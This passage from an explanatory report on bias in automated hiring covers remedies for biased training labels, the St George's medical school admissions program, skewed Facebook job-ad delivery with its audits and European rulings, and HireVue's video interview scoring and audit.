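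If erasure were complete, a hiring model using those numbers would give men and women the same spread of scores, and any cut-off would pass the same share of each. That would solve the problem in the invented archive whichever label was used. It would also hide any real difference in skills between the men and women who applied, which could make the scores less accurate. Erasure also requires the developer to know the sex of the people in the training data, and it can give false reassurance if it is incomplete. Simai and colleagues write that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

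### Changing the label

If the bias comes from past hiring decisions, a developer can train the model to predict how well hires turned out instead. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) showed mathematically that when a prejudiced person chose those hires, the resulting model can even favor the group that faced the prejudice.

Suppose 100 men and 100 women have identical résumés. Half of each group interview well, and 80% of those would succeed in the job, compared with 40% of the rest. A prejudiced manager hires all the men but only the women who interview well. The men he hires succeed 60% of the time and the women 80%. A model trained only on résumés, sex and how those hired performed will rate women higher than men, because the manager held women to a higher standard.

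Rambachan and Roth make clear that the result is fragile. If the developer records every rejected applicant as a failure, the women's success rate in the example falls to 40 out of 100, and the model again prefers men. The theory also assumes that the employer measures success fairly, which is doubtful when the measure is a manager's rating. Even a reversal may not benefit the employer. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compared the two labels in a theoretical model and found that, beyond a certain level of prejudice, the firm earns more by copying the prejudiced decisions. The performance label also takes longer to collect, since the employer has to wait to see how its hires perform.

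### Constraining results by group

A developer can also leave the label unchanged and require the results to be more equal. The most direct way is to give women a lower cut-off, but since 1991 Title VII has forbidden US employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race or sex. A company that tries to avoid disparate impact in this way may commit disparate treatment. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, also warned that techniques for removing bias create difficulties under antidiscrimination law.

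A less direct method penalizes unequal results while the model is learning, then scores every applicant with the same formula and cut-off. It is less clear whether the 1991 ban covers this method, because the finished model never uses an applicant's sex. The developer still needs that information for training, and Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues point out in *What's in a Name?* (2019) that it may be unavailable or unlawful to use. They instead use people's names during training as a rough substitute, so nobody has to record their sex.

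Dropping features takes little work and carries less legal risk than either method, because the same rule applies to everyone and nobody's score depends directly on their sex. But it leaves in other features that act as proxies for sex, so an employer that drops the word "women's" can still face a disparate impact claim over the results.

### Interviewing people the model is unsure about

Another remedy changes how the employer uses the predictions. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. According to MIT Sloan, there were nearly 90,000 over 40 months, and the company rejected roughly 95% of them at the résumé stage. The researchers built one model that picked the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed, and a second that added a bonus for uncertainty. If two applicants each have a predicted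 10% chance, with a margin of error of 2 points for the first and 8 for the second, the second model scores them 12 and 18 and selects the second applicant for an interview. That applicant's result, good or bad, improves the model's later predictions.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
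| Model with a bonus for uncertainty | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models chose a larger share of women than the recruiters did. So a model trained on a company's past hiring doesn't always mark women down, even if it sharply reduces the share of Black and Hispanic applicants. An employer that checked only the results for women would have thought the standard model was an improvement.

The model with a bonus for uncertainty led to about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model, but it still did far better than the recruiters. It also found better candidates than a standard model with quotas for each group. When the researchers withheld race, ethnicity and sex from the model, it still chose more women and more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had, which makes it easier to defend legally than a quota.

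These are simulations, however, and the company never used either model to choose its interviewees. Li and colleagues had to estimate the hiring chances of applicants who never got an interview from the outcomes of similar applicants who did. Their main measure of success was whether the company hired someone, so the label could still reflect any prejudice among its interviewers.

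## St George's Hospital Medical School and the selection program its own doctors reported

About thirty years before Amazon's project, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that copied its staff's past decisions. The program chose whom to interview for places on a medical degree. It was not strictly a hiring system, but it helped decide who could become a doctor, because British school leavers had to get into medical school first.

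### Copying the selectors by hand

Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its selectors, began writing the program in the 1970s. Reading applications took a lot of time, and he also hoped a program would remove inconsistencies between selectors.

Most rejections happened at this first stage. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, puts the number of applicants at about 2,000 a year. The school interviewed about a quarter of them and offered places to roughly 70% of those interviewed. That makes about 500 interviews and 350 offers, so about 1,500 of the 1,650 people it turned down never got an interview. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* gives 2,500 applicants but the same proportions.

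Amazon's models learned patterns from old résumés. Franglen wrote his program's rules by hand, after studying how he and his colleagues graded applications, and adjusted them until they fitted the panel's grades. In 1979 both the program and the human selectors assessed that year's applicants to the school, and their assessments matched 90% to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

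Lowry and Macpherson concluded from this match that the program reflected existing bias and added none. They were probably right, but the figure doesn't prove it. If a perfectly fair panel picked 500 of 2,000 applicants and a biased program replaced 60 of them with 60 others, the two would disagree about 120 people and still agree 94% of the time. This example treats the figure as a rate of agreement, as IEEE Spectrum does, but the editorial calls it a correlation, which is a different measure. Franglen's own explanation is better evidence that the bias came from the panel. When colleagues asked about the rules on names and birthplaces, he said he had derived them from earlier admissions.

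### Fifteen points for a name

The national application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. The program then used the categories "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". According to IEEE Spectrum, the program could deduct 15 points for a non-European name alone, and it deducted three points on average from women. But a high score apparently counted against an applicant, so in practice these points were added as penalties.

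This method could misclassify individuals. A Black applicant named Williams who was born in London might have escaped the penalty, while a white woman with the married name Patel might have received it. But the program still marked people down directly because of their race and sex, which US law would call disparate treatment and British law calls direct discrimination.

### How two lecturers found out

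Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, and Joe Collier, a clinical pharmacologist, were senior lecturers at St George's who had already studied discrimination at medical schools. *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine* (Gulliver, 2019) describes the survey they published in 1986. They took the names of students sitting final exams at 11 London schools in 1982, 1983 and 1984 and sorted them into European and non-European, checking photographs where they could and counting doubtful cases as European. The share of non-European students varied widely between schools, which Burke and Collier attributed to discrimination.

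St George's had one of the higher shares, so it was not an obvious suspect. But when Collier interviewed applicants, he noticed a handwritten number on each form and guessed that it was a score. He recalled what followed in a blog post 34 years later (Collier, 2020, *a racist episode a necessary reminder*). He wrote four letters to the dean asking how the school selected students, and got one reply, which did not answer the question. The dean told him in a corridor that he would not understand the program and that everything was under review.

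In November 1986 Collier happened to pass an open office where William Evans, a junior administrator, was entering applications. Collier saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen. He asked Evans to enter the current applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. He then asked Evans to change the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, and the score rose to 37. Evans told him that the applicant would get an interview with the first score but not with the second.

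Collier's test was close to a name-swap test, but he ran it on the real system and changed the categories directly. Because he changed sex and race together, he could not tell how much each contributed to the penalty, although Evans said race counted for much more. The 18-point gap equals the 15-point penalty for a name plus the average three-point penalty for being a woman. The exact match is partly luck because the three points were only an average, but the two accounts support each other.

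Franglen then came into the room. Collier told him the program was illegal and had to stop, and Franglen answered, "It used to be worse."

Collier writes that Evans raised the problem internally in 1984, and that his manager told him to keep it confidential, in the words of an internal memo, "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". According to IEEE Spectrum, other staff who reviewed the program also noticed the rules on names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them that the effect would be marginal.

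*Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports a different account from the school, which said it had no idea the program included race and that nobody had raised the point when staff reviewed it. Many people at St George's may not have known, but it is hard to believe that nobody did if the 1984 memo is as Collier describes it. The official inquiry criticized both the many staff who did not know what the program contained and those who knew but failed to report it.

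The day after the test, Burke and Collier wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act 1976, and sent a copy to the Equal Opportunities Commission, its counterpart for sex discrimination. They also gave the dean a copy. Lowry and Macpherson date the report to the Commission to December, so Collier's timing may be slightly off. In IEEE Spectrum's account, the two lecturers instead acted after they heard about the internal review. Collier's version is the better guide to how they found out because he was there, although he wrote it long afterwards.

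### What the Commission found

The Commission investigated and reported in February 1988 that the school had discriminated by race and sex in its admissions. As many as 60 of the 2,000 applicants each year may have been denied an interview solely because of their race or sex.

Accounts differ on who the 60 were. Lowry and Macpherson, writing within weeks of the report, say the school may have refused them because of their sex or racial origin. Younge says all 60 were non-Caucasian.

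Sixty is only 3% of all applicants, but it could be a large share of those the program penalized for their names. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) reported in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* that 11.2% of medical school applicants nationally had non-European surnames in 1981 and 22.9% in 1986. If St George's applicants matched the national mix, between about 220 and 460 a year had such surnames. On Younge's reading, the program would then have denied an interview to between one in eight and one in four of them.

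The number who lost a place is less certain. If the 60 had done as well at interview as everyone else, about 42 would have received offers. The real number may be lower, because some were probably near the cut-off and a few may have got in later by another route.

The school cooperated with the inquiry, and the Commission decided not to serve a non-discrimination notice, the formal order that the Act allowed. St George's tried to contact people who might have suffered and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. Collier says the school used the program for four years. If 60 people missed out on an interview each year, that makes 240 people, or 80 for every place offered. By then, some of the others would have been studying elsewhere or have given up on medicine, so an offer might have come too late to help them.

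Beyond the individual remedy, the Commission recommended that anyone taking part in selection that uses a program should find out what the program contains, that no one person should have sole charge of any stage, and that selectors should be trained on discrimination. It also wanted the national application form to ask about racial origin, so that schools could compare the people they accepted with the people who applied. The central admissions body began collecting those figures in autumn 1989. McManus and colleagues credit this partly to the inquiry and partly to earlier research.

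### A school with a better record than most

St George's admitted more minority students than most London medical schools. In Burke and Collier's survey, 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Schools with more students with non-European names also tended to have more women. These findings seem inconsistent with the charge that St George's discriminated against minority applicants and women.

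Part of the answer is that students who took their finals between 1982 and 1984 had mostly started about five years earlier, before the program took over the screening. The 12% therefore reflects selection by people and can't show whether the program was fair.

Younge reports that Black and Asian students still seemed well represented in every year of the student body. He attributes this to clearing, in which British universities fill leftover places after exam results come out. Among the school's non-Caucasian entrants, 37% came through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasians. Many minority applicants whom the school had passed over in the normal round seem to have earned the grades and got in anyway.

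In a class of 150 with 18 non-Caucasian students (12%), those percentages would mean that about 7 of the 18 came through clearing, along with 15 of the other 132. Without the clearing entrants, the non-Caucasian share would fall from 12% to about 9%. An official who looked only at the final intake would miss that difference, just as a good overall impact ratio can hide one bad stage.

The intake figures are also weak evidence for or against discrimination without the number of applicants. An intake of 12% looks fair against the 11.2% of applicants nationally who had non-European surnames in 1981, but it is only about half of what one would expect from the 22.9% in 1986 if all groups were equally qualified. McManus and colleagues make the same objection to the 1986 survey, which could not prove discrimination at any school because it did not compare applicants with equivalent qualifications.

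The school's admissions record doesn't refute the charge of discrimination. The program gave individual applicants worse scores because of their names or sex, and a woman who missed an interview wasn't helped by the school admitting others like her. But the record weakens any claim that St George's was unusually hostile to minority applicants. Lowry and Macpherson found it "more worrying than reassuring", because it raised the question of what other schools were doing.

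Later research suggests they were right to worry. McManus and colleagues followed 6,901 people who applied in 1990. Among British applicants with similar qualifications, the odds of acceptance were 1.46 times as high for white applicants as for those from ethnic minorities, compared with 2.7 times in a 1986 group. Applicants with non-European surnames did significantly worse at 12 of the 28 British medical schools. Surname predicted rejection better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were using names, as the program had.

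The same researchers found no disadvantage for women in 1981, 1986 or 1990. The penalty may have existed only at St George's, or a penalty of a few points may have been too small for a national study to detect.

### Why this case could be proved

The Commission could prove its case because the program's weights were readable. Anyone who opened the program could see the penalty for a non-European name, and Collier could see the effect by changing two entries on a screen. The program took race and sex as inputs and penalized applicants for them directly, whereas Amazon's models penalized women only indirectly, through words on their résumés. If Franglen had left out race and sex, proxies might have carried some of the penalty, and Collier's test would have missed it.

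Although the program's weights were readable, the bias continued until someone who understood its importance reported it outside the school. Staff who looked at the rules accepted Franglen's assurance, and many others never looked because they treated the machine as beyond question.

Nobody seriously disputed that the school used the program, either, as it had done all the initial selection since 1982. Amazon denies that its recruiters ever used its tool to evaluate candidates. Burke and Collier could also turn to a regulator with the legal power to demand documents, while Amazon's insiders went to a reporter, who could only ask the company for comment.

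The school had the application forms and the program's scores, so it could also identify the applicants it might have harmed, write to them and offer them places. The applicants had no way to discover the penalty themselves. Dastin's article on Amazon identified no woman who had lost a job.

Amazon's insiders stayed anonymous, while Burke and Collier reported their employer under their own names. Collier writes that most colleagues ostracized him and that people told him he had disgraced the school and given up any chance of a professorship. He eventually became a professor and received a public apology. Burke had expected an easier time than Collier, whom he thought white colleagues would treat as a traitor. According to Gulliver, St George's reduced Burke's role as a consultant, and he never became a professor.

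## Job advertisements that Facebook showed mostly to one sex

If people never apply for a job because advertising software didn't show it to them, the employer can't trace them the way St George's could trace the applicants it had rejected. Researchers have studied this problem most closely on Facebook, where an employer can ask to show an ad to every adult in a region and still reach almost only men or almost only women.

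Public concern first focused on employers who deliberately showed job advertisements mostly to one sex. In October 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica revealed that Facebook let advertisers of jobs and housing exclude people by traits such as gender and race. According to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021), Facebook took two and a half years and several legal fights to remove the feature. In 2019, to settle a group of US lawsuits, it stopped employers from targeting job advertisements by age, gender or ZIP code. As Ali, Korolova and colleagues pointed out in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), the settlement left a second cause in place. Facebook itself chooses which members of the employer's audience see the advertisement, and that choice can produce a skew, meaning one group sees it much more than another.

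### How the auction picks an audience

The employer describes the audience it wants, sets a budget and chooses an objective, such as clicks on a link. Each time Facebook has room to show an advertisement to someone in that audience, it runs an automatic auction among all the advertisers who want to reach that person. According to Facebook's documentation, the winner is the advertisement with the highest "total value", which combines the bid, the estimated chance that people will act on the advertisement, and its quality and relevance to that user.

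Suppose a garage bids $2 per click on an advertisement for a mechanic, and Facebook predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women would click. Leaving quality aside, the advertisement is worth 6 cents when shown to a man and 4 cents when shown to a woman. If the best rival advertisement is worth 5 cents for either, the garage wins only the auctions to reach men, even though women would have supplied 40% of the clicks if equal numbers of men and women had seen the advertisement. Real auctions divide men and women less completely because rivals and predictions vary from user to user, but they can still turn a modest difference in predicted interest into a large difference in who sees a job.

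Competition among advertisers can skew an advertisement's audience toward one sex even if men and women are equally interested. If other advertisers pay more to reach women, an advertisement with a small budget will reach mostly men. Ali and colleagues ran the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones.

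### Eleven jobs and one audience

Ali and colleagues ran advertisements at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, to separate Facebook's predictions from these market effects. Differences in who was online or what rivals were bidding would affect every advertisement equally. They spent more than $8,500 in all. For the main test, they advertised eleven kinds of job, using five different photographs for each, and linked each advertisement to real listings.

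The advertisements for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers inferred it from location. They had built their target audience from North Carolina voter records, using white voters from some regions and Black voters from others.

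The researchers tested whether these gaps arose because men clicked on the lumber jobs and Facebook's software responded by showing the ads to more men. They took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that a person saw only a white square. When they targeted all US users, masculine pictures reached an audience that was 58% male, compared with 44% for feminine ones. They found no significant difference between the audiences for the invisible pictures and the visible ones. Nobody could have reacted to a picture they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images itself and predicting who would like them.

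The researchers cautioned that their results covered their own advertisements and might not hold for every lumber job on Facebook. The study also did not rule out a legal defense for Facebook, because US law lets an employer prefer people who meet a genuine requirement of the job, and fewer women than men may have experience in logging.

### Pizza drivers and grocery drivers

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tested that defense in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by advertising jobs in pairs. The jobs in each pair had similar requirements, but one employer or industry had many more women than the other.

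| Job | More men | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 98% of drivers are men | Instacart: over 50% of drivers are women |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all staff are women | Netflix: 35% of technical staff are women |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: women fill 17.9% of such jobs at car dealers | Reeds Jewelers: women fill 62% of such jobs at jewelry stores |

Anyone qualified to deliver pizza is about as qualified to deliver groceries, so advertisements for the two jobs should reach about the same share of women if a platform considers only qualifications. In February 2021 the researchers ran three such pairs of advertisements, each three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant skew in the same direction as the existing workforce's.

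On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant skew, and the ninth was barely over the threshold. On a platform with no skew, nine comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about 37% of the time. But the evidence that LinkedIn showed its ads evenly is weaker than the evidence that Facebook didn't. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' sex, so the researchers inferred it from location, targeting men in half of North Carolina's counties and women in the other half, and LinkedIn withheld the county for 31% to 43% of views. In one run, women made up 46% of the identified viewers for the jeweler and 52% for the car dealer, but the samples were so small that a gap had to reach about eight points to count as significant. The audit could therefore have missed a small skew.

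The researchers had asked both platforms to find people likely to respond, as most employers would. Facebook could also argue, then, that it was only doing what the advertiser had requested. So Imana and colleagues repeated the Facebook tests with the "reach" objective, which is supposed to show an advertisement to as many people as possible. The gaps narrowed, but for each kind of job at least two of the three runs still showed a significant skew. The employer's choice of objective can make the skew worse, but it doesn't explain all of it.

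Women may be more interested in working for Instacart than for Domino's, as Facebook could still argue, and the paired tests can't rule this out. But interest is not a qualification, and a woman who would have wanted the Domino's job loses her chance because of a prediction about people like her. The garage example shows that this can happen even when the prediction is accurate.

### The legal risk of testing with false profiles

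Both research teams bought advertisements through ordinary accounts, as any employer could. Researchers can also create false profiles of job seekers who differ only in sex and compare the jobs each one sees, an online version of the name-swap test. Imana and colleagues avoided false accounts because they take a lot of work and most platforms' rules forbid them.

Breaking those rules might also have been a crime in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, punishes anyone who accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds their authorized access. Prosecutors could argue that a researcher who lies on a profile has no authorization, because the site's terms require true information.

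Four academics and a news publisher, represented by the ACLU, challenged the law in 2016 in the case now known as Sandvig v. Barr. Two of the academics, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, wanted to test hiring sites for discrimination by posting false profiles and job openings. Mislove later worked on the 2019 Facebook audit. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington, D.C. ruled that violating a public website's terms of service does not by itself break the law. Because the researchers' plans were therefore not a crime, he dismissed the case as moot without deciding whether the First Amendment protected them.

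The trial judge's reading helped researchers but didn't fully protect them, because it doesn't bind other courts. In June 2021 the Supreme Court read the same law narrowly in Van Buren v. United States, but left open whether a site's written terms can ever make access unlawful. The Justice Department went further in May 2022 with a policy that fictional accounts on hiring websites do not justify federal charges on their own, though a later administration could change it. A platform can also close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract, regardless of criminal law.

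Buying advertisements avoids most of this risk, but it costs money. Imana and colleagues spent nearly $5,000 and several months measuring only one kind of skew across three pairs of jobs.

### Tests in Britain and five other countries

In April 2019, Global Witness, a campaign group based in Britain, found its first clue in Facebook's public archive of advertisements. Only 3% of the people who had seen a post for jobs at Facebook itself were 55 or older, although nearly 20% of the company's UK users were in that age group.

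Two years later Global Witness advertised four real jobs on Facebook in the UK. It asked Facebook to show the ads to adults anywhere in the country and chose the objective that favors people likely to click on the link. Men made up 96% of those who saw the ad for a mechanic and 75% for a pilot. Women made up 95% for a nursery nurse and 77% for a psychologist. Global Witness also submitted job ads that deliberately excluded women or people over 55. Facebook approved these, but Global Witness withdrew them before anyone saw them.

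In later tests the group advertised real jobs in France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the UK. According to Ekklesia, which reprinted the group's announcement, men made up 90.9% of those who saw the mechanic's job across the six countries, and women made up 78.6% of those who saw the preschool teacher's job. In the Netherlands, 97% of those who saw a receptionist's job were women.

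These tests were simpler than the American audits because Global Witness didn't pair jobs with similar requirements. Some of the gap could therefore reflect who is trained as a mechanic or a nursery nurse. But the mix of people on Facebook can't explain the percentages, since the same instructions produced an audience that was almost entirely male for one job and almost entirely female for another. The tests also led to legal proceedings in Europe.

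### Why job seekers and employers rarely complain

A woman who wanted to work as a mechanic in 2021 had no way of knowing that Facebook had shown a job advertisement to other people instead of her. Ali and colleagues compare this with newspapers, where anyone who suspects that jobs are being advertised in a paper aimed at men can buy a copy. To look for those advertisements on Facebook, she would have to change the gender on her public profile, and even then she couldn't see or correct what the software had inferred about her.

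An employer's usual checks don't detect that an advertisement was shown mostly to men. Suppose a garage's job advertisement reaches 960 men and 40 women, and one in ten of each applies. The garage interviews half of the applicants of each sex, which is 48 men and 2 women. The impact ratio, which compares the rates at which the two groups are selected, is 1.0 because it counts only people who applied.

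The garage could notice the skew if it looked, since Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw each post. But it can do little to correct the skew. The rule that stops a US employer from excluding women also stops it from asking for more women in the audience. The garage could raise its budget, choose the "reach" objective or use a different picture, but these might not work. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case flying* describes a construction workers' union that used pictures of women and neutral targeting and still got an audience that was two-thirds male. An employer with plenty of applicants also has little reason to try.

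In 2021 Global Witness asked the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), for formal advice on its plan to advertise jobs on Facebook. The ICO's *Global Witness Facebook Advertising DPIA Briefing Paper* and an accompanying email, which the regulator has since disclosed, record that this was the only "complaint" it had received about the matter. Staff also noted that the ICO had never examined Facebook's targeting algorithm. The ICO declined to give the advice because the test advertisements had already run, but said it would review the case by other means.

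### The Dutch and French decisions

On June 12, 2023, Global Witness and two women's rights groups took their results to equality bodies in the Netherlands and France. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on February 18, 2025, that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had indirectly discriminated by gender when it showed job advertisements to Dutch users. Indirect discrimination is roughly what US law calls disparate impact.

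The complainants won their case against Meta without seeing its algorithm. Their lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, explain in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in* that the Institute accepted the Global Witness tests as enough to presume discrimination. Meta then had to refute that presumption and failed. The Institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to counteract what it finds. The ruling puts the burden on the company that has the data. Outside testers can only approximate that data by buying advertisements.

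Meta conceded that gender can be one of the algorithm's inputs, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, but did not rebut the claim that using it could promote stereotypes. Meta also argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. The complainants had also alleged age discrimination, but the Institute did not find any.

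France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025, and Meta publicly rejected it the next month, as Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported. The French body gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Neither decision has the force of a court order, because the Dutch Institute's rulings are not legally binding and the French body made recommendations.

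Meta's main public defense, from 2023, is that it does not allow advertisers to target job advertisements by gender. This is a good answer to what ProPublica found in 2016, but it doesn't address the later tests, in which the advertisers targeted neither sex.

### What Meta has changed

Facebook introduced limits on targeting job advertisements in the United States, then extended them to Canada and later to the European Union. Meta's *Discriminatory Practices*, an undated page of its advertising rules, requires employers to declare job advertisements and use only approved targeting options if they are based in the United States or advertise there, in Canada or in parts of Europe. Ali and colleagues had warned in 2019 that such limits would not fix skewed delivery and could even increase it, because advertisers who can't narrow their audience leave more of the choice to Facebook.

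A second US settlement dealt directly with how Facebook delivers advertisements. In 2022 Meta settled a Justice Department lawsuit over housing advertisements by agreeing to build a system, under court oversight, to reduce the disparities its algorithms caused. Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) criticises the agreement for covering only housing advertisements and only US users. Meta said in January 2023 that it would extend the system to US job advertisements. The US audits of 2019 and 2021 may therefore not describe how Facebook now delivers job advertisements in the US.

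There is less sign of change in Europe. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, the Dutch group behind the complaint, discussed the case in October 2026 in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. Bannor said the ruling set a precedent as the first in which an equality body confirmed that a big technology company has such a duty of care. The interview mentions no change to the algorithm in the 20 months since the ruling.

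Ali and colleagues suggested several remedies. Facebook could turn off its predictions for job advertisements and show them to a random sample of the employer's audience, although an advertisement with a small budget might still reach fewer women if other advertisers pay more to reach them. Or it could move job advertisements to a separate section that users search. A woman looking for work as a mechanic could then find a garage's advertisement even if the software predicted that she wouldn't click on it.

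## Video interviews scored by HireVue's software

HireVue, a company based in Utah, added automatic scoring to its video interview software in 2014. Applicants who record an interview know that an employer is judging them, but they may not know whether a person or a program is doing it. By 2019, more than 700 companies had used the video software, as Harwell reported in *A face-scanning algorithm increasingly decides whether you deserve the job* (2019). More than 100 employers, including Hilton and Unilever, were using the scoring, which had analyzed over a million job seekers.

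### How an interview became a score

The applicant sat alone in front of a webcam or phone and answered about six questions chosen by the employer in 30 minutes. HireVue's software analyzed the applicant's words, vocal features such as tone, and small facial movements. One interview could yield up to 500,000 data points. Facial movements could account for up to 29% of the score, and words and voice made up the rest.

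To build a model for a particular job, HireVue had the employer's current staff, from the best performers to the worst, take the same interview as applicants. It then matched their answers with measures of their success, such as sales or how quickly they resolved customers' calls. The model was trained to predict these measures, so it favored applicants who looked and sounded like the employees who were already doing well.

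The software sorted applicants into high, medium and low tiers. Employers could choose someone from the bottom tier, but several told Harwell they mostly focused on the people the system ranked highest. Applicants did not see their scores. Nicolette Vartuli, a student who had smiled often and used positive keywords, did not get a banking job and could only guess why.

HireVue promoted the product as a way to widen recruitment. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, told Dastin in 2018 that employers using such automation "weren't going back to just Ivy League schools." Recorded interviews can do this without scoring, because anyone with a phone and an internet connection can take one. Unilever credited HireVue with helping to raise what it called "diversity hires" by about 16%, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of the scores from that of reaching more people.

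### Three make-up artists who had to reapply for their jobs

In 2020 the make-up company MAC, owned by Estée Lauder, was cutting jobs in the UK and told staff to reapply for their own positions through a process that included a HireVue interview. Three women, identified in a 2022 BBC documentary as Anthea, Lizzie and Onieka, lost their jobs after the interview. None of them had received a warning about her performance, according to Personnel Today's *Estée Lauder staff win payout after being ‘sacked by algorithm’* (2022). For one question, the women had to describe how to create a smokey eye without being able to demonstrate it.

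Anthea Mairoudhiou said she had expected a person to watch the recording and mark it. Estée Lauder replied that it had told everyone in advance about the HireVue assessment and the role of technology in it (Pure Beauty, *Estée Lauder settles out of court with staff*). Lizzie appealed inside the company. She said the response repeated a sentence about algorithms, artificial intelligence and 15,000 data points, which she did not consider an answer. Mairoudhiou later said that the tool had marked down her body language (Nachiappan, 2024, *'I thought I was going mad'*).

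The women began legal proceedings, and Estée Lauder settled out of court for a sum they could not disclose. No tribunal ruled on the case, so it set no precedent on how far an employer may rely on such a score. Pure Beauty nevertheless wrote that the women had won their legal challenge.

Estée Lauder said that facial recognition made up only 0.25% of the overall assessment, and that performance data and other feedback made up most of it. That is a good answer to the charge that the women lost their jobs because of their faces, but the 0.25% figure doesn't show how much the interview counted. The interview would be about 1% of the assessment if facial recognition made up 29% of the interview score, but 25% if it made up only 1% of that score. *Taking the ‘human’ out of HR*, an article by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, says the whole interview counted for 1%, but Estée Lauder's figure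 covered only facial recognition.

An interview that counts for less than half of the total score can still decide who keeps a job. If the interview counts for 30% and everything else for 70%, an artist who scores 40 on the interview and 80 on everything else gets 68 overall, and ranks below a colleague who scores 70 on both.

The women could contest the result because they were employees. They knew their own records, had colleagues who had taken the same interview, and could use an internal appeal before taking legal action. They had also lost their jobs, which gave them more reason to fight. Thompson and Lloyd, two employment lawyers, note that an employee facing redundancy is more likely to challenge a decision than a job candidate is. Even so, the women could show only that the result didn't fit their records. They had no figures to show whether the software treated one group worse than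 another.

### The complaint to the trade regulator and the end of facial analysis

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, filed a complaint about HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in November 2019. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices, so EPIC did not need to find a rejected applicant who could prove discrimination.

EPIC's *In re HireVue* sets out two charges. The first was deception, because HireVue said it did not use facial recognition while its software analyzed facial expressions. The FTC had used the term "facial recognition" to include software that analyzes a face to predict emotion, though HireVue's denial makes sense if the term means only identifying a person. The second was that secret scoring was unfair, because it could keep people from getting jobs and they had no real way to avoid or challenge it. EPIC's archived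 page on the case lists no decision by the FTC.

HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis. It said it had made the change in March 2020, after its research found that the visual component no longer added significant value. Parker also told SHRM that the feature "wasn't worth the concern it was causing people" (*HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*). EPIC (2021) pointed out that the announcement came a year after its complaint. Both the research and the pressure may have contributed to the decision.

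A component worth up to 29% of a score could add almost nothing to its accuracy if other components carry much of the same information. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said that what people say and what their faces do often align closely. If friendly words and smiles usually occur together, a model may split the weight between them, and removing the smiles then reduces accuracy only slightly.

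In December 2020, HireVue was still removing visual features from its existing models as each came up for annual review. That explains how the make-up artists' assessment could include facial analysis, although City A.M.'s *Estée Lauder settles with former staff over algorithm redundancies* places it after the UK's furlough scheme, which began in March 2020.

### What the audit examined

In 2019 HireVue declined to open its system to an independent audit. The next spring it commissioned one from O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of algorithms. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only one use of HireVue's ready-made assessments, screening graduates and other people early in their careers. The software scored candidates on eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability. The highest-ranked candidates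 went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

ORCAA concluded that these assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." It did not examine the custom models that HireVue built from an employer's own performance data. HireVue (2021) announced the result and called the audited product "a representative use case", but the auditors had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative". Low (2021) republished a critique by someone who had read the audit and objected that HireVue's announcement made a narrow check sound broad. To download the audit, the critic had to agree not to share it.

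The audit described some real safeguards. HireVue calculated impact ratios by sex, race and age, and said it would not release an assessment if a disparity was both large and statistically significant. It also dropped features that correlated highly with those traits, unless they were useful for predicting the outcome, so a proxy for sex, race or age could stay in the model.

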